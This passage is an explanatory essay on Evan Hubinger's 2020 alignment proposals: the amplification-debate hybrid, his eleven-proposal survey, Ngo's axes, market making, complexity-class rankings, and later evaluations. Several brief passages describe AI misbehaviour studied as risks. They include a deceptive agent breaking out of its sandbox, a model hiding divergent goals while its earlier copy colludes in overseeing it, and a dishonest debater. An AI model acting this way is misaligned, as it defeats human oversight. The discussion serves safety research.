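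As a simplified example, suppose the question is whether a certain huge number has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater can run a test that shows it does without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but identifying which may require finding the factors, which can be far too hard. The honest debater can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument, and a judge who checks a few steps of each may find nothing wrong with either.

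The 2018 complexity results avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to roughly the class MA, which covers problems whose whole proof is short enough to write out and check. Debate may still save the judge time on those problems.

Amplification has the same weakness. H may split a question into subquestions that M can't answer, and the resulting tree can look as sound as a good one until somebody checks every branch. Combining amplification with debate doesn't help, because both can fail in this way.

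A later protocol, prover-estimator debate (2025), addresses the problem by building decomposition into the debate. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns each a probability without having to say which one is false. The prover then chooses a probability to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of 50%. The prover can exploit those numbers only if it knows which one is too low, so it can no longer benefit from an error it can't locate itself.

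*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the result as giving complexity-theoretic conditions under which recursive debates remain sound. One condition, stability, requires that small changes in the probabilities of the steps not overturn the conclusion. Many long arguments don't meet it. Hubinger's procedure has no estimator, so a debater whose only honest reply is that one of the steps must be wrong succeeds only if Amp(M′) rates that reply as more helpful than an argument with no visible gap.

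## Comparing and recombining proposals as a research method

Combining amplification with debate was the first of several such exercises for Hubinger. Over the following months he took existing proposals apart, compared them on common criteria and recombined their parts. Describing his work in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), he said that there are many ways to combine current AI techniques and that he wanted to know which would most likely produce an aligned system.

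### From one hybrid to eleven proposals

Hubinger's May 2020 survey separates debate from the rest of the hybrid. In the February proposal, the reward came from debates between copies of Amp(M). In the survey's tenth proposal, the reward can come from any task that a human carries out with M's help. Debate is one example, for which Hubinger cites his earlier post.

The eleventh proposal develops a remark from the opening of *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, that one could train two separate models instead of one model on a joint objective. An agent learns by ordinary RL, while M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human what they need to know to predict the agent's actions. The developers then discard the agent and keep M. Since M's extra task is now prediction, checking M for myopia should be easier than in the hybrid. But the agent may be deceptive, and before the developers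 discard it, it could break out of its sandbox or choose actions that distort what M learns.

Hubinger compares proposals using two criteria besides outer and inner alignment. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its whole lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if all went well, could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He includes these criteria because a system too weak to be useful would be safe but help nobody, as would doing nothing.

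Debate is promising for training competitiveness because self-play has worked well in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But debate, unlike those games, needs a human judge, which limits how much training data developers can collect. Imitative amplification can perform only as well as HCH, the tree of people it imitates. If a problem takes a flash of insight that the tree can't reproduce, the trained model M will fail at it however well training goes.

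A reader of the forum version doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness were different, since more training usually improves performance. Others replied that most training setups eventually stop improving, and that training is a one-time cost while poor performance is an ongoing disadvantage. Shah had a more serious reservation, which was that he didn't usually think of outer alignment in terms of optimal behaviour, which can be strange in ways that may not matter. For almost any real loss function, the best policy is arguably to tamper with the computer that calculates the loss. If he is right, the survey's standard for outer alignment is flawed in the same way for all eleven proposals.

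### The empty cells

Shah also noticed that seven of the eleven proposals pair a recursive technique, in which models help people supervise models, with a technique for robustness. Two others pair a non-recursive technique with transparency tools. One of these uses RL in a world designed to reward cooperation, and the other learns a reward for a narrow task from human feedback. The remaining two fit neither pattern. In microscope AI, people would train a model on a great deal of data and inspect it to find out what it had learned, without ever letting it act. STEM AI would do science and engineering in a sandbox, with little knowledge of people.

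The seven recursive proposals use six recursive techniques and three robustness techniques, which form a grid of 18 possible combinations. One row is recursive reward modelling, in which people train a model of what to reward, with help from models trained the same way. One column is intermittent oversight, in which Amp(M) inspects M whenever the target network changes, but M does not train on the result.

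| Recursive technique | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training | Transparency tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Covered | Covered | – |
| Approval-based amplification | – | Covered | – |
| Recursive reward modelling | – | Covered | – |
| Debate | – | – | Covered |
| Amplification with an auxiliary RL objective | – | Covered | – |
| Amplification alongside RL | – | Covered | – |

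Eleven cells are empty. When a reader asked how many serious proposals the list was missing, Hubinger said that many would just be further combinations of items already on it, such as recursive reward modelling with intermittent oversight, and that covering them separately wouldn't add much.

The one row with two entries gives him some support. Imitative amplification has the same outer alignment properties with either robustness technique, so that part of the assessment carries over from one entry to the other. Inner alignment carries over less easily because in most of these proposals M helps to oversee M, so a change in what M trains on also changes the overseer. Hubinger makes this point about the tenth proposal, where the added reward could make M a better or worse overseer. A reader therefore can't assess an empty cell just by copying from its row and column.

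More than 18 combinations are possible. The fifth row is itself a combination, and it joins the first row to the fourth when debate is the RL task. A proposal could also use two or three robustness techniques at once, which would bring the total to 42.

### Ngo's six axes

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, liked the survey but was puzzled by the choice of proposals, since one could produce many more by combining their components. Later in 2020 he suggested describing proposals by the degree to which they have each of six properties.

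| Axis: how far the proposal relies on… | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Good human supervision | Imitative amplification | Microscope AI, STEM AI |
| A specific structure | Recursive reward modelling | Multi-agent training |
| AIs competing in training | Debate, multi-agent training | Microscope AI, STEM AI |
| Natural language | Debate, amplification | STEM AI |
| Interpreting the network | Microscope AI | Some need none |
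| The choice of environment or data | Multi-agent training, STEM AI | Most others |

Ngo meant the axes to generate ideas as well as sort them, by asking what would happen if a proposal moved along one axis. For instance, STEM AI is among the least adversarial proposals, so he wondered about a version with competing AIs that would imitate how scientists criticise each other. A grid of existing parts would not produce this idea, because the survey's list does not include rival scientists. The axes are vaguer than a grid, though, and Ngo admitted that comparisons of how "structured" two proposals are will always be very subjective.

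Ngo also rewrote the main recursive techniques as variants of one procedure, in which the next version of M learns to imitate Amp(M), earn its approval, maximise a reward it specifies, or win debates against it. A reader objected to the debate version, because in the original debate game a model argues against itself and a human judges without help. Ngo replied that the judge and one debater can together count as Amp(M), and the other debater then has to beat Amp(M) by Amp(M)'s own standards. On this view, the techniques Hubinger combined differ only in how M learns from Amp(M), which makes it less surprising that they fit together.

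### Market making

A month after the survey, Hubinger published his next variation on debate, *AI safety via market making* (June 2020). In this proposal, one model, M, predicts what a human will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, Adv, tries to output whatever would move that prediction the most.

Suppose the question is whether the traveller should go to Bali, and M predicts an 80% chance that the human will end up saying yes (the numbers are invented). Adv generates the argument that the passport won't arrive in time, and M's prediction drops to 30%. Adv then generates one about expedited passports, and the prediction rises to 75%. This continues until nothing Adv can generate changes the prediction. A fully trained M should predict 75% immediately, because it has learned to anticipate the arguments. The developers keep M and discard Adv.

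The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if something happens. A trader with a small budget b who can change the probability of the event from p to q can profit by buying shares before making the change. If q is higher than p, "yes" shares bring an expected gain of b(q − p)/p. If q is lower, "no" shares bring an expected gain of b(p − q)/(1 − p). Bigger changes earn more in both cases. A stable price means that no such trader has a profitable move left, and in Hubinger's version the moves are arguments.

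Hubinger assessed market making on the survey's four criteria, mostly by comparing it with debate. Debate settles on the best arguments for the two most convincing positions, while market making should include every argument that could change the human's mind. Market making shares debate's risk that people find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, and it requires aligning two models instead of one.

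Hubinger thought the largest advantage of his proposal over debate was that it made myopia easier to check. A debater has to plan over a whole debate, so an inspector must work out whether the planning stops at the end of that debate or extends to later ones. Adv should not plan beyond its next statement, so any longer plan is a warning sign. Christiano had rejected Katja Grace's earlier scheme for buying the truth from a liar because it also required myopia. A liar who thinks ahead would sell the information in tiny pieces to earn more. Hubinger counted the need for myopia in his proposal's favour because he thought nearly every approach would need some form of it.

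One commenter disagreed with Hubinger about competitiveness. In market making, M learns at best what the human would think after reading a certain number of arguments without trusting their source. In debate, the hope is that a transcript of the same length represents an exponentially larger tree of arguments that nobody has to read. If that hope is sound, market making loses debate's main attraction.

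*AI safety via market making* suggests in a footnote that someone work out how to combine market making with the hybrid. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) later tested market making alone in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted two copies of the same language model to play M and Adv for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. They then compared M's first and final answers to questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

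Models in the Qwen family improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test. GPT models gained 2.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and lost one point on questions about justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five tests. The baseline was M's first answer, so some of the improvement may come from giving M a second attempt. More importantly, the experiment didn't train either model, and M estimated whether claims were true, not what a person would come to believe, so the incentives Hubinger cared about were absent. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both models took part in good faith. Their bibliography credits Hubinger's post to Cameron Holmes, who had built an earlier toy version.

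### Ranking by complexity class

In July 2020 Hubinger tried a more mathematical comparison, extending the analogy that Irving and colleagues had used for debate. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats the human as a program that can solve only problems in P (those solvable reasonably quickly) on its own, but can consult an arbitrarily powerful model. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly.

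The first list placed debate, recursive reward modelling and the ordinary forms of amplification at PSPACE. Six days later, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* moved all of them except debate up to EXP.

| Class | What it contains | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems solvable reasonably quickly | Plain imitation of a human |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory | Debate |
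| EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time | Market making, ordinary amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Everything a program can decide, given unlimited time | Amplification and market making with pointers |

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, so the opponent can't change its story unnoticed. Pointers let people in the tree refer to texts too long to read.

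The proof for amplification shows what the comparison involves. Suppose a computation may take exponentially many steps. The human at the top asks M for the state of the machine at the end. Whoever answers asks M for the few details they need from the step before, and so on back to the start. Each person does very little work. The number of steps is still easy to write down, just as "1,000,000" takes only seven digits.

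These results are lower bounds, so a higher place in the table may mean only that someone has found a better proof, which is what led to the week's revision. The table leaves out the hybrid, but when training ends in pure imitation, the hybrid would rank with amplification, which is already above ordinary debate. Adding debate to amplification doesn't raise its rank, because the table compares only optimal models, not benefits during training.

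One commenter took the same difficulty further, arguing that we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, as these proposals would at their optimum. The machines we do build would therefore fall short of the optimum, so safety arguments that assume optimality wouldn't apply to them. Another commenter agreed that real models will fall short, but replied that it is still useful to know where training is heading, and that the complexity classes are only an analogy for human abilities. People can solve small instances of puzzles that are intractable in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

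Researchers still use the approach. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes using it to determine when oversight schemes have desirable equilibria, when they are impossible, and how large their errors can be.

### How other researchers responded

The hybrid itself attracted little attention. Shah told Hubinger that he liked the basic idea but didn't understand the details, and that by default he would leave it out of his newsletter. After their exchange, he included it a week after the post appeared. He called it a reasonable algorithm to study, but suspected that a simpler one without debate would have the same advantages. The forum page for *Synthesizing amplification and debate* lists five links to it from elsewhere on the site, two of them from Hubinger's later posts.

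The survey was much better received. The forum's editors promoted it, one reader called it their favourite post of all time, and a later reviewer ranked it among the most important texts of the decade. Shah welcomed it because no single article had previously given a full picture of even one proposal. Readers asked for regular updates, and Hubinger said he would be more willing to write a new edition each year than to maintain one permanently.

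Ngo's axes drew less attention. Nearly two years after he posted them, a reader was surprised that they had only a few comments and one link from another post. The reader wondered whether a better framework had replaced them or whether hardly anyone was doing comparative work.

So researchers valued the comparison far more than the combination. That seems reasonable for 2020, when nobody could run most of these schemes at a useful scale and a clear overview helped people decide what to work on.

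### Are more combinations worth having?

In 2025, Shah argued for projects in which researchers design a complete AI system, apply several safety techniques to it, and show that the result is both capable and safe. He thought much of the value would lie in learning how to combine the techniques. When a reader asked for examples, he didn't know of any, but he suggested combining a form of amplified oversight with MONA, a method that trains an agent one step at a time on an overseer's judgement of where each step leads. Hubinger's hybrid would be a natural candidate for such a project, but it is a sketch without experiments, so it doesn't show that the resulting system is capable or safe.

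Recombination may keep researchers working on the same few ideas. A commenter on the survey counted some kind of recursive supervision in at least eight of the eleven proposals and had mixed feelings about it. The overlap might mean the approach is promising, but it also leaves the proposals poorly diversified, since one discovery about recursive supervision could undermine most of them.

The same concern applies within a single hybrid proposal. Two safeguards that each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Hubinger's proposals give several reasons to expect shared failures. In the comments on the survey, he observed that all of them need some ability to interpret networks for inner alignment to work. Many also use M, the model being trained, or a recent copy of it as the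 overseer's assistant. Another reader described a case in which M realises that its goals differ from ours and decides to hide this. When the human asks the previous version of M to help examine it, that version comes to the same realisation and makes the same decision. Hubinger agreed that the problem was real and hoped that verifying myopia would rule it out, but every layer of oversight would then depend on that one check.

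A rough test for a proposed hybrid is whether the new part would still work where the old one fails. Debate passes this test only for errors that a motivated opponent can find.

Applying the test takes judgement, which is scarcer than proposals. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about after discussing them in pairs.

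Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that experienced researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that prompted it.

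The proposals were for experiments rather than whole training schemes like Hubinger's, and the labels record which proposals researchers preferred, not which projects succeeded. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, since the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. A model could fill in the survey's eleven empty cells in minutes, but this evidence suggests it would be little help in choosing among them.
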